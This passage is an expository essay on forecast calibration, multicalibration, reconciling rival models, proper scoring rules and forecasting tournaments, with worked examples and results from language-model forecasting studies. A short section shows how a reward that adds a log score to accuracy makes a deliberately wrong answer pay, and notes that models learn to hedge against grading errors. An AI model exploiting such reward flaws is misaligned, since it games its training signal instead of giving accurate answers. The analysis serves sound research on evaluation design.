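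| Features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration, with all the answers in one group. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics cut the Brier score by a further 4.5–15.0%. On three of the four question sets, the reasoning groups alone did better than the topics alone, so how the model reasoned apparently predicted its errors there better than the topic did.

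Fedorova and colleagues distinguish between two reasons for including a group. A provider may owe its users good calibration on medical questions, whether or not the topic helps to predict errors. A group of answers whose reasoning sounds hesitant is included only because it makes the forecasts more accurate. It doesn't matter much whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, as long as its features correlate with errors. An extra group can lower the Brier score only if it reveals something about the errors that the existing groups miss, and even then it sometimes doesn't.

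### When two models disagree

Two models can both be multicalibrated on the same groups and still give very different probabilities for the same person, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) gives a medical example. Guidelines recommend aspirin for people at high risk of coronary heart disease but not for those at low risk, and doctors have several validated scores for estimating that risk. When Kent and Shah compared three of these scores on a nationally representative population in 2012, the recommendation depended on the choice of score for at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin. The scores agreed more often for men than for women.

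Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) proved in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that data can always reduce a large disagreement between two models, where they differ by more than e on a share a of all cases.

1. Divide these cases into those where the first model gives the higher probability and those where the second does. At least one of the two parts contains a share of a/2 or more.
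2. In that part, one model is higher than the other by more than e in every case, so their average probabilities also differ by more than e.
3. The actual share of events in that part is a single number, and it can't be within e/2 of both averages. At least one model is therefore wrong there by at least e/2 on average.
4. Shifting that model's probabilities by its gap lowers its Brier score by m × d², which is at least (a/2) × (e/2)² = a × e²/8.

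The disagreement itself therefore supplies the group that neither side had thought to check.

For example, suppose two models estimate the chance that each of 1,000 patients will return to hospital, and they differ by more than 20 percentage points on 300 of them. The guaranteed improvement is 0.3 × 0.2²/8 = 0.0015. Suppose also that the first model is higher on 180 of the 300, with an average estimate of 60% against the second model's 30%, and that 63 of the 180 (35%) do return. The first model is then 25 points too high on average for those 180 patients, and the second is 5 points too low. Lowering the first model's estimates for them by 25 points improves its Brier score by 0.18 × 0.25², or about 0.011, which is more than seven times the guarantee. The improvement is as small as 0.0015 only when each model is higher on half of the 300 patients, the estimates differ by barely 20 points,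 and the actual return rate in each half is midway between the two models' estimates.

We can then compare the models again and repeat. If both start with a Brier score of 0.2, their scores can fall by at most 0.4 in total, so after at most 266 repairs the models will differ by more than 20 points on fewer than 30% of patients. The published procedure, Reconcile, rounds each shift to a fixed grid, which helps its results carry over to new cases. The rounding halves the guaranteed improvement to a × e²/16 and so doubles the maximum number of repairs.

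*Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, by Roth and Tolbert, draws a philosophical conclusion from this theorem. They separate the problem of finding a probability for one person from that of choosing a model that makes predictions about many people. They argue that the second problem is easier, even though the model has to settle the first one thousands of times, because a large disagreement between models always provides a large group on which to test them. If two equally accurate models disagree about many people, at least one of them can be improved, so nobody has to choose between them arbitrarily.

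The data requirement is reasonable for a large organization. If both models start with a Brier score of at most 0.1, and we want them to agree within 5 points on 95% of cases, Roth and Tolbert estimate about 800 repairs and 34,000 cases. These figures leave out constant factors, and the explicit bound in the 2023 theorem allows as many as 25,600 repairs, which is still not many for a computer. The requirement doesn't grow with the complexity of the models or with how much information is recorded about each person. But the data must be new to both models, and both sides have to accept it as a fair sample.

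### Agreement, truth and the single case

Reconciled models may still be wrong. Roth and colleagues imagine two worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so the chance on each day is either 0% or 100%. No record of the weather could tell us which world we live in. Two forecasters who always say 50% agree, so they have nothing to reconcile. They would have no reason to change their forecasts until a third forecaster, who could predict the rainy days, showed with her better Brier score that they could improve.

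In 2021, Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to judge a model even if data can't reveal individual probabilities. Their standard, outcome indistinguishability, generalizes multicalibration. It compares two copies of a list of cases. One records what really happened. In the other, each outcome is drawn at random using the model's probability for that case. The model passes if no test in a chosen collection can reliably tell the copies apart. Multicalibration corresponds to tests that use only a case's groups, its stated probability and its outcome. Stricter versions also allow tests that use information about how the model works. A model can pass whether or not true individual probabilities exist, but someone still has to choose the tests.

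The theorem also guarantees very little about any particular person. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about nearly everyone else doesn't help him. Roth and colleagues reply that because such cases are rare, it is feasible to treat them differently, for instance by sending them to a panel of experts or by using whichever forecast is more favourable to the person. This is sensible advice for an institution, but it doesn't tell us Kasey's probability. It doesn't settle the probability for someone in the other 99% either, since both models could be wrong about them in the same way.

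Chang and colleagues go further and present Reconcile as a solution to the reference class problem because, they argue, choosing between classes is equivalent to choosing between models. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* concludes that the problem remains for individual predictions but can't add up to large, irresolvable disagreements across a population. This more modest conclusion is easier to defend. Alfred was the only Canadian scout at the rodeo, so there were no similar spectators on whom to test rival models.

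### Choosing the groups

With multicalibration, we choose a collection of groups instead of a single reference class. We can't avoid that choice by including every possible group, because only a model with perfect foresight could be calibrated within all of them.

Leaving out a group can hide miscalibration. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that LLaMA3, an open model from Meta trained mainly on English, was calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. A developer who corrected LLaMA3's confidence by topic, using only English questions, would miss its miscalibration in other languages.

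We also need enough data on each group. The amount required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million doubles that part of the requirement. Small groups increase the requirement much more, so the usual definitions allow a larger error in a smaller group, with the permitted squared gap inversely proportional to the group's share of cases. If a group with half of all cases may be off by 4 points, a group with 1% of them may be off by 28. This reflects how precisely we can measure each group, but it also means that small minorities get the weakest guarantee, even though the method is meant to protect them.

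A group must also be identifiable from what someone has recorded. If a hospital doesn't record whether its patients live alone, it can't check its forecasts for those who do. Roth and colleagues answer a similar worry by saying that we can add any missing detail to the record, since the amount of data they need doesn't depend on how much the record contains. That works if we know what is missing and can collect it. A chatbot's developer may have the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not know whether the user is a nurse or a frightened parent.

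For language models, there is also no agreement on which population to use. Every share in the formulas above, including m and a, is a share of some larger set of cases. An insurer can use its customers as that set. For a language model, the shares depend on the set chosen, since medicine might make up half of a test set and 2% of what users ask. *What is calibration?* points out that there is no natural probability distribution over propositions, so calibration across everything a forecaster might be asked isn't well defined.

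Multicalibration helps with part of this problem. If a model is calibrated on medical questions and on legal questions, it will be calibrated on any mixture of the two, so we needn't know the mixture in advance. But this holds only if the questions within each topic stay similar. A model calibrated on medical exam questions may be badly calibrated on patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor corrected on trivia may fail on politics. They suggest that signs of doubt in the reasoning may carry over better than topics. Their corrections based on reasoning did transfer well between question sets, although each predictor still worked best on its own question set.

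Höltgen and Williamson set out further choices that most calibration scores leave implicit. We can group cases by the probability the model gave them, as expected calibration error does, or by how similar the cases are. Grouping by probability is largely a habit from weather forecasting. The people who checked those forecasts had only the probabilities and the outcomes, and forecasters used round numbers such as 10% and 20%, so the groups seemed natural. Grouping by probability works well for detecting general overconfidence. Grouping by similarity shows where a model goes wrong, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. Medical questions, for example, could be grouped by disease, by wording or by the harm a wrong answer would do.

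Someone also has to choose the size of the groups, which involves the same trade-off as choosing between wide and narrow reference classes. The groups can be separate bins, or each case can have its own group of nearest neighbours. Someone then has to decide how to combine the gaps into one score. If nine groups are each off by 2 points and a tenth group of the same size is off by 30, the average gap is 4.8 points and the largest is 30, and a developer could truthfully publish either figure.

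Höltgen and Williamson conclude that no way of grouping is "correct" and suggest using several. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) also notes that the choice of grouping is subject to the reference class problem. In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025), Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson point out that some of the many recent notions of calibration serve different purposes and can't be ranked against each other. So we learn little from the label "multicalibrated" unless we also know the groups, the permitted error and the population.

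People other than the developer can also choose the groups. Roth and colleagues propose "contestable" models, which come with a fixed sample of data for settling challenges. Anyone may name a group on which they think the model is wrong. If the group is large enough and the error is substantial, the challenge succeeds and the model's owner has to repair the model. One sample can settle a very large number of challenges, so patients' organizations or regulators could test groups that the developer never considered. Challengers would still depend on what the sample records and whom it includes, and a challenge could fail simply because the group is small.

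### Do equal scores mean the same thing?

People often defend calibration within groups by saying that it makes equal scores mean the same thing. If a risk score of 8 out of 10 corresponds to an 80% risk among both black and white defendants, a judge can supposedly read every 8 the same way. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that this defense assumes an answer to the reference class problem.

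Hu's example is Emily, a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Among people with a score of 8, the frequency of the predicted outcome depends on how we classify her:

| Emily's class | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

We can infer from calibration by race that her 8 means 80% only if race is the right class for her. To conclude that all 8s mean the same thing, we would need the right class for everyone with that score, and it probably differs from person to person. Hu adds that if we had a method for finding the right class, we could look up the frequency for each person directly and would not need calibration as evidence of what the scores mean.

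An obvious response is to add sex to the list of groups. In Hu's example, where all the subgroups are the same size, one round of repairs would raise the men's probability from 80% to 92.5% and lower the women's to 67.5%, leaving the averages by race and age correct. Emily's probability would then be 2.5 points from the frequency among white women of 20, instead of 10. But a black woman of 35 would also get 67.5%, and the frequency in her narrow class is 80%. The forecasts improve, but equal forecasts still correspond to different frequencies. We could keep dividing the groups, but Emily has many other attributes to divide by, such as her job, medical history and home town. Hu accepts that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate, but denies that accuracy gives equal scores the same meaning. She contrasts her view on this point with those of Roth and colleagues and of Höltgen and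 Williamson.

Hu considers two replies. The first is that the claim was only about groups, so women's 8s and men's 8s mean the same thing on average. She answers that an algorithm scores individual people, and an accurate group average is little comfort to someone whose own score is misleading. The second is from the philosopher Brian Hedden, who is concerned with unfairness to people because they belong to a group. He argues that using a score that is miscalibrated by race seems to treat people differently because of their race. Hu objects that a judge who acts on the score alone isn't treating Emily as a white person any more than as a woman or a 20-year-old. Statistics can show that scores are less accurate for a group, but we need other facts about the algorithm and its history to show that group membership is the reason.

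Hu is right about what an individual can infer from a score, but her argument is weaker when applied to people who make decisions about many cases. A hospital planning how many beds to keep free needs accurate totals for each ward, and it can get them without knowing the correct probability for any one patient. This is close to Höltgen's view that forecasts should be calibrated on the sets a decision-maker cares about. Hu leaves open that calibration may be useful for other reasons, such as finding where a system needs closer investigation.

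A developer that has multicalibrated a chatbot's confidence by topic and language can tell a patient how often the chatbot's 80% answers to medical questions in her language have been right. But she can't conclude that any two of those answers are equally likely to be true, because one may concern a common drug and the other a rare one.

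## What proper scoring rules settle and what they leave to the designer

After choosing the cases, someone still has to choose a scoring rule, and a bad one gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose the penalty is |p − y|, the distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

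Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a stranger example. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A forecaster who gives each colour a chance of 1/3 is off by 2/3 on the colour drawn and by 1/3 on each of the others, for a total of 4/3. A forecaster who gives every colour a chance of zero is off by only 1 in total, whichever ball is drawn.

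### Why honest reporting pays

The Brier score removes this problem by squaring the distance. Let b be the probability that the forecaster believes and p the one she states. Then

expected Brier score = b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²

= (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The second term doesn't depend on what she says, and the first is zero only when p = b. So the Brier score is proper, and misreporting worsens her expected score by (p − b)². For example, saying 100% when she believes 70% adds 0.09.

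The log score is proper too. Plain accuracy counts a forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%. It is only weakly proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% can say 51% or 99% and expect the same score. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept accuracy as a sanity check on yes-or-no forecasts but never as the main measure.

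The proof holds however the forecaster arrived at b. In the version of the rodeo where 20 spectators paid, one forecaster might put the chance that Alfred did not pay at 10%, because he was a scout, and another at 33%, because he was Canadian. Each expects to score best by stating her own number, so a proper score gives neither of them a reason to change her reference class.

*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, separates two ways a forecast can fall short. A reporting gap is the difference between the probability the model states and the one its evidence supports. An information gap is the difference between the probability its evidence supports and the one all the available material would support. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive for a reporting gap, but a model that misses an important news article can report honestly and still be far off.

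A forecaster who uses a badly chosen reference class will eventually score worse, but only on the questions someone has decided to ask. If a forecaster states the same probability p for every case in a set where a share f of the events happen, the algebra above gives an average score of (p − f)² + f(1 − f). A forecast that each spectator at the rodeo is 98% likely not to have paid scores about 0.02 over the whole crowd. Over the ten scouts alone, it scores 0.86, while a forecast of 10% scores 0.09. Whoever writes the question set therefore helps decide which reference class scores best.

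### What goes into a Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that n_k of the N forecasts state p_k and a share f_k of those events happen. Let f be the base rate in the whole question set. Then

Brier score = Σ (n_k / N)(p_k − f_k)² − Σ (n_k / N)(f_k − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, which Murphy called resolution, measures discrimination, and we subtract it because it improves the score. It is larger when events happen much more often after some forecasts than others. The third term depends only on the questions and is highest, at 0.25, when half the events happen.

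We can apply this to the 87 mathematical conjectures that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra tried to solve in the study by Khaitan and colleagues. With the stated probabilities grouped into five bands, miscalibration adds 0.267 to the score, the base rate adds 0.093, and discrimination subtracts 0.010. The total is 0.350, which differs from the actual score of 0.351 because of variation within the bands. If we replaced each stated probability with the success rate in its band, the score would fall to 0.083, only slightly better than the 0.093 someone would get by always stating the overall success rate.

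This replacement is also the easiest way to understand the split. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, shows that the miscalibration term is how much recalibrating the forecasts improves their score, and the resolution term is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on a reference forecast, usually the base rate. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split from the Brier score to all proper scores.

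The analyst has to choose the recalibration method, the bins and the reference forecast. Siegert tried two references on forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a relative of the Brier score for numerical quantities. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run spread of temperatures, but only 0.043 against a simple prediction from the previous summer's temperature. The second reference was harder to beat because summers had been getting warmer.

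Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only the first of Murphy's three parts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a study of rewards for training language models, therefore reports ECE but uses the Brier and log scores to choose the best method.

### Cardinals and coin flips

Paleka and colleagues show how much a forecast's calibration can differ from its usefulness. In their example, a hundred cardinals meet to elect one of themselves pope, and the question set has one question per cardinal, on whether he will be chosen. One forecaster gives everyone 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, who include the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95.

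| Forecast | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Five front-runners | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who will win. The second is less well calibrated, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true and none of her 0.5% forecasts did. She still gets the better Brier score, which seems right.

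The example is a little unfair to calibration, though. At most one of the five front-runners can become pope, so the success rate of the 10% forecasts can only be 0% or 20%, and they have to look miscalibrated. Over many conclaves, if the pope came from her front-runners half the time, her 10% forecasts would come true 10% of the time. Her advantage on the Brier score also depends on the outcome of this one conclave, because all hundred questions are about the same event. If an outsider had won, she would have scored 0.0104, worse than the forecaster who gave everyone 1%. On average, her list does better if it has more than about a 28% chance of including the pope.

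The Brier score has a weakness of its own. Suppose a question set has 50 questions like coin flips, with a base rate of 50%, and 50 about rare events, with a base rate of 5%. Someone who always states the right base rate averages 0.25 on the first kind and 0.0475 on the second. Paleka and colleagues compare two ways of improving on that:

| Forecaster | Coin-flip questions | Rare events | All 100 |
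|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Some skill on coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The first forecaster loses even though she knows exactly which rare events will happen. She can gain at most 0.0475 per rare question, while her rival can gain more per coin flip by stating 72% for the likelier side and being right 72% of the time. Under the log score, the rival would need to reach about 80%. Under either rule, the result depends heavily on how many questions of each kind the set contains. Forecasting tournaments adjust their scores for differences in question difficulty.

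If the rare event is a magnitude 9.3 earthquake, most people would prefer the forecaster who can predict it. The Brier score is arguably still working properly here, since rare events leave less uncertainty to remove, so we can't explain what is wrong with it without considering how people will use the forecasts.

### Whose decisions count

In the earlier umbrella example, the penalty was 1 point for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 for going without one on a wet day, so it was worth carrying when the chance of rain was above 25%. Dividing both penalties by 4 gives 0.25 and 0.75. In general, someone who acts whenever the probability is at least t loses t by acting when the event doesn't happen, and 1 − t by failing to act when it does.

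Now imagine a crowd of people with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, who all act on the same 70% forecast of rain. If it stays dry, everyone with a threshold below 70% has carried an umbrella for nothing. Adding up their losses, with a weight of 2 to set the scale, gives

∫ 2t dt from 0 to 0.7 = 0.7² = 0.49

If it rains, the people with higher thresholds get wet, and their losses add up to

∫ 2(1 − t) dt from 0.7 to 1 = 0.3² = 0.09

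These are the Brier scores for a 70% forecast, and *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives the same calculation for any forecast. The Brier score is the total loss of a crowd in which every threshold is equally common.

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish proved that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted total of this kind. The converse, that every such total is proper, is easier to see. An honest forecast leads each person to the choice the forecaster thinks best. If she believes b but states p, everyone whose threshold t lies between the two makes a choice she thinks is wrong. Given her belief, each of them has an extra expected loss of |b − t|, as *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) sets out. With a weight of 2 at every threshold, these losses add up to (p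 − b)², the penalty for misreporting that we found earlier.

Choosing a proper rule therefore means choosing how much each threshold counts. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares methods of combining forecasts, points out that the log and Brier scores can rank the methods differently for this reason. An emergency planner who would act on a 1% chance of a flood has reason to prefer the log score, but someone who bets on close elections doesn't.

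The log score's emphasis on extremes is also the main complaint against it. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes the objection that the score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to wrongly give zero probability to something extremely improbable. If the event happens, that one mistake makes the average score infinitely bad, however good the other forecasts are. Such a penalty may be appropriate for a system that controls a dangerous process, but it is absurd for one that recommends films.

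Levinstein argues that the right scoring rule for each person depends on the decisions she expects to face. Someone with a 30% belief in rain may have to decide whether to take an umbrella, drive, or accept a bet. Since she doesn't yet know which, she can value the belief by averaging over the possible decisions, and by Schervish's theorem, that average is a proper scoring rule. Many philosophers would rather measure accuracy without reference to practical aims, and they usually choose the Brier score. But they have to explain why we should rule out the plain distance |p − y|, which looks like a natural measure of closeness to the truth. Levinstein's account rules it out because no group of sensible decision-makers would have losses that add up to it.

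His account is harder to apply to a chatbot. Its developer would need to know how thresholds are distributed among millions of users, and would still have to decide whether a nurse's threshold should count more than a quiz player's. Reporting AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, doesn't avoid this decision. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes the statistician David Hand's result that the AUROC of a calibrated model is also an average over thresholds, with weights that few people would choose.

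The theorem also assumes that whoever uses the forecasts acts sensibly on them, which language models don't always do. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the relevant probabilities and costs and asked it to choose an action. With its reasoning turned off, it chose the best action only 87–90% of the time. They also found that using a squared-error score to reward models for accurate probabilities didn't necessarily improve the models' decisions.

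The theorem is useful when a company hides its model's probabilities. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, pick a random threshold for each true-or-false question and find out only whether the model's probability is above it. They add a chosen amount to the model's score for one of the two answers, which some companies let customers do, and see which answer comes out. If the probability is above a threshold of 40% and the statement is false, they record a loss of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The average of these losses is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. With 1,000 questions, the random thresholds add an error of at most about 0.02. The added error can be much larger for the log score, because it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily.

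### Designing a rule for a purpose

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, introduced a family of proper rules that makes the choice of weights explicit. A rule in the beta family gives threshold t the weight

t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1)

up to a constant. The designer sets α and β. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. As both grow together, the weight gathers around 50%, and the rule approaches plain accuracy. To concentrate on another threshold, the designer chooses α and β so that α/(α + β) equals it.

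For the walker with the umbrella, whose threshold is 25%, Buja and colleagues' recipe suggests α = 1 and β = 3. Under that rule, the penalty for a 10% forecast on a day when it rains is about twice the penalty for a 90% forecast on a day when it doesn't. Under the Brier score, both penalties are 0.81. Putting all the weight on exactly 25% would give forecasts of 26% and 99% the same score, so a forecaster would have no reason to distinguish them. Spreading the weight also protects the walker if she has misjudged her threshold.

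The effect of these parameters is easy to misjudge. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies a beta rule with α = 2 and β = 4 to AI agents that predict whether they will complete a task. According to the paper, a smaller α puts more weight on overconfident predictions of success, which can delay handing the task to a human. Compared with the Brier score, that is true of low and middling predictions. But with the weights scaled to add up to 1, the penalty is 0.33 for a 90% prediction if the agent fails, and 0.59 for a 10% prediction if it succeeds. Someone who mainly fears confident failures should swap α and β, which swaps the two penalties. This makes sense in terms of thresholds, because a confident failure most hurts people who would rely on the agent only if they were nearly sure of success.

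### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities for the outcome that someone records, which may not be what happened. Forecasting platforms sometimes resolve questions wrongly, and Paleka and colleagues cite repeated disputes on the betting site Polymarket. They also report that an automated system they used in earlier work, which searched the web to resolve questions, got 1–5% of them wrong.

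Suppose that a resolver gets the outcome wrong with probability e, whatever the question. An event with a true probability of b then has a probability of

e + (1 − 2e)b

of going down as a "yes". That is the number that earns the best expected score under any strictly proper rule. If 2% of resolutions are wrong, a forecaster who is sure that an event has a 0.1% chance should say 2.1%. Under the log score, honesty about the event costs her 0.146 on average, and the adjusted number costs 0.102. Under the Brier score the difference is only 0.0004.

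Paleka and colleagues prove a related result for a question set in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who reports every one of them exactly gets a worse log score, on average, than one who never goes below some limit t or above 1 − t. The best limit is

t = 2e / (1 + 2e)

With 2% errors, this means raising any probability below 3.8% to 3.8% and lowering any above 96.2% to 96.2%. The gain is tiny because few questions in such a set have extreme probabilities. It would be larger in a set full of near-certainties.

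Paleka and colleagues conclude that wrong resolutions make scoring rules not strictly proper. We could also say the rules are still proper, but for a different question, whether the resolver will record a yes. On either description, a model trained on these scores learns to hedge against grading errors. The paper's calculation assumes errors are equally likely on every question. Real errors are probably more common on ambiguous questions, and a model could learn that pattern too.

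### Training one model under five rules

Developers also use proper scoring rules to train models, by rewarding answers that score well. This can go wrong if the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer plus the log score of its confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, so the model does better by giving the wrong answer. If we subtract the Brier score instead of adding the log score, an answer with a chance b of being right, given with confidence b, scores b − b(1 − b) = b² on average, so the answer most likely to be right is always best. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the guarantee of both accuracy and calibration covers only a particular class of proper rules.

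This difficulty doesn't arise when the question is fixed and the model supplies only a probability. In theory, all strictly proper rules then have the same optimum. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also produce the same forecaster. The study trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, separately under five rules: the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score (bounded like the Brier score, but with a different shape), and two beta rules. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%.

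The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One asked whether the Trump administration would announce an end to or suspension of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026, and the model could use only articles published by 15 January. For each of the 7,076 training questions, the model wrote eight separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. Training then made the model more likely to produce the forecasts that scored above the average of the eight, and less likely to produce the others. Turtel and colleagues tested the results on 965 other questions, with five forecasts for each.

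| Training rule | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.043 | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.110 | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.725 | 663 |

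About 28.5% of the test events happened, so always stating that figure would give a Brier score of 0.204. Every trained model scored better than both this baseline and the untrained model. The models trained with the log and Brier scores had almost the same Brier score, but the log model's expected calibration error was a quarter lower. Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration.

Turtel and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate three sources of improvement. Bias is a tendency to put probabilities too high or too low overall. Information is the variation in the forecasts that tracks what will happen, and noise is the rest of that variation. The figures are percentages of the untrained model's Brier score, as the statistical model estimates it, and a negative number means training made that source of error worse.

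| Training rule | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

Most of the improvement under every rule came from reducing bias. The log and Brier models improved by nearly the same amount overall, but more of the log model's improvement came from steadier forecasts, while more of the Brier model's came from forecasts that responded better to the evidence.

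Most of these comparisons use only one training run per rule, so chance could affect the results. When Turtel and colleagues trained the log and Brier models three times each, the log models had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the two tied on AUROC. The Brier model's small lead in the first table was therefore probably luck. The log models still had a lower average ECE, 0.043 against 0.066, though one of their three runs reached 0.063. The difference in information and noise appeared again in the repeated runs, and is the study's best evidence that the rule changes the kind of forecaster that training produces.

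The models trained on the other three rules did worse than expected when scored by those same rules. The spherical and Beta(2,8) models each came third of the five trained models on their own rule, and the Beta(8,8) model came last on its own. If each model had learned to serve the thresholds that its rule emphasizes, we would expect it to score well on that rule. So the experiment doesn't show that a developer can choose a rule to suit some users and get a model that serves them best.

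Turtel and colleagues also used one base model, one set of news questions and the same training settings for every rule, which may have suited some rules better than others. Output length varied more than sevenfold, so the models didn't use equal amounts of computation.

Why would rules with the same optimum train different forecasters? Propriety fixes where the best expected score lies, but says nothing about how steeply the score rises towards it. Buja and colleagues show that, if an event's true probability is b and the model says p, the expected loss changes with p at the rate

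(p − b) × (weight at p)

The weight therefore sets how strongly training pulls a forecast towards the right value. At p = 10%, with each rule's weights scaled to add up to 1, the pull under Beta(8,8) is about 400 times weaker than under the Brier score. Training with Beta(8,8) therefore gives almost no reward for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 10% one. Most of the news events didn't happen, so many questions called for low probabilities, which may explain why Beta(8,8) did so little to improve calibration.

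These differences would disappear with unlimited data and training, and a model able to give the right probability for every question. Real training stops early and uses single outcomes. When an unlikely event happens, the log score penalizes forecasts that gave it a very low chance much more than the Brier score does. The choice of rule therefore affects which of the eight forecasts the model imitates, and small differences can build up over 200 rounds of updates.

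Which profile is better depends on how people will use the forecasts. Low noise matters more to a user who asks once and acts on the answer than to one who can run the model several times and average much of the noise away. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts for each question, the Brier model's score improved from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

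## Forecasting tournaments: who picks the questions and the baseline

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on whatever questions are asked, but the organizers of a forecasting tournament choose those questions. They also decide what counts as an answer and whom or what the forecasters have to beat. Each of these decisions can move a forecaster up or down the rankings.

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for probabilities that he could check. His results, published in 2005, showed that the experts had on average done worse than simple statistical rules. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast several hundred geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, won. It called roughly the top 2% of its volunteers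 "superforecasters". Tetlock later co-founded Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The two organizations now disagree about how well the AI systems forecast.

### Turning the future into questions

To score a forecast about war between India and Pakistan, someone has to define war. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give a 2025 question about whether hostilities would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties, with at least one death, between 2 June and 30 September. Anyone with good records can check that, but it isn't quite what people were worried about. If missile strikes killed 300 civilians and no soldiers, the answer would be no.

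A question also needs a source for its answer. Another of their examples is whether Wikipedia will still list the swimmer Summer McIntosh as the holder of a certain world record on a given date. If she lost the record that morning and nobody had updated the page, the recorded answer could still be yes. Forecasters are therefore predicting what the source will show, as with the wrongly recorded outcomes discussed earlier.

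Even a long set of rules can leave room for argument. In 2025, users of the betting site Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a black jacket, and several news outlets called his outfit a suit. People disputed the outcome, and holders of a cryptocurrency token, who vote on such cases, settled it as no. Someone who correctly predicted what he would wear could still have lost by expecting it to count as a suit.

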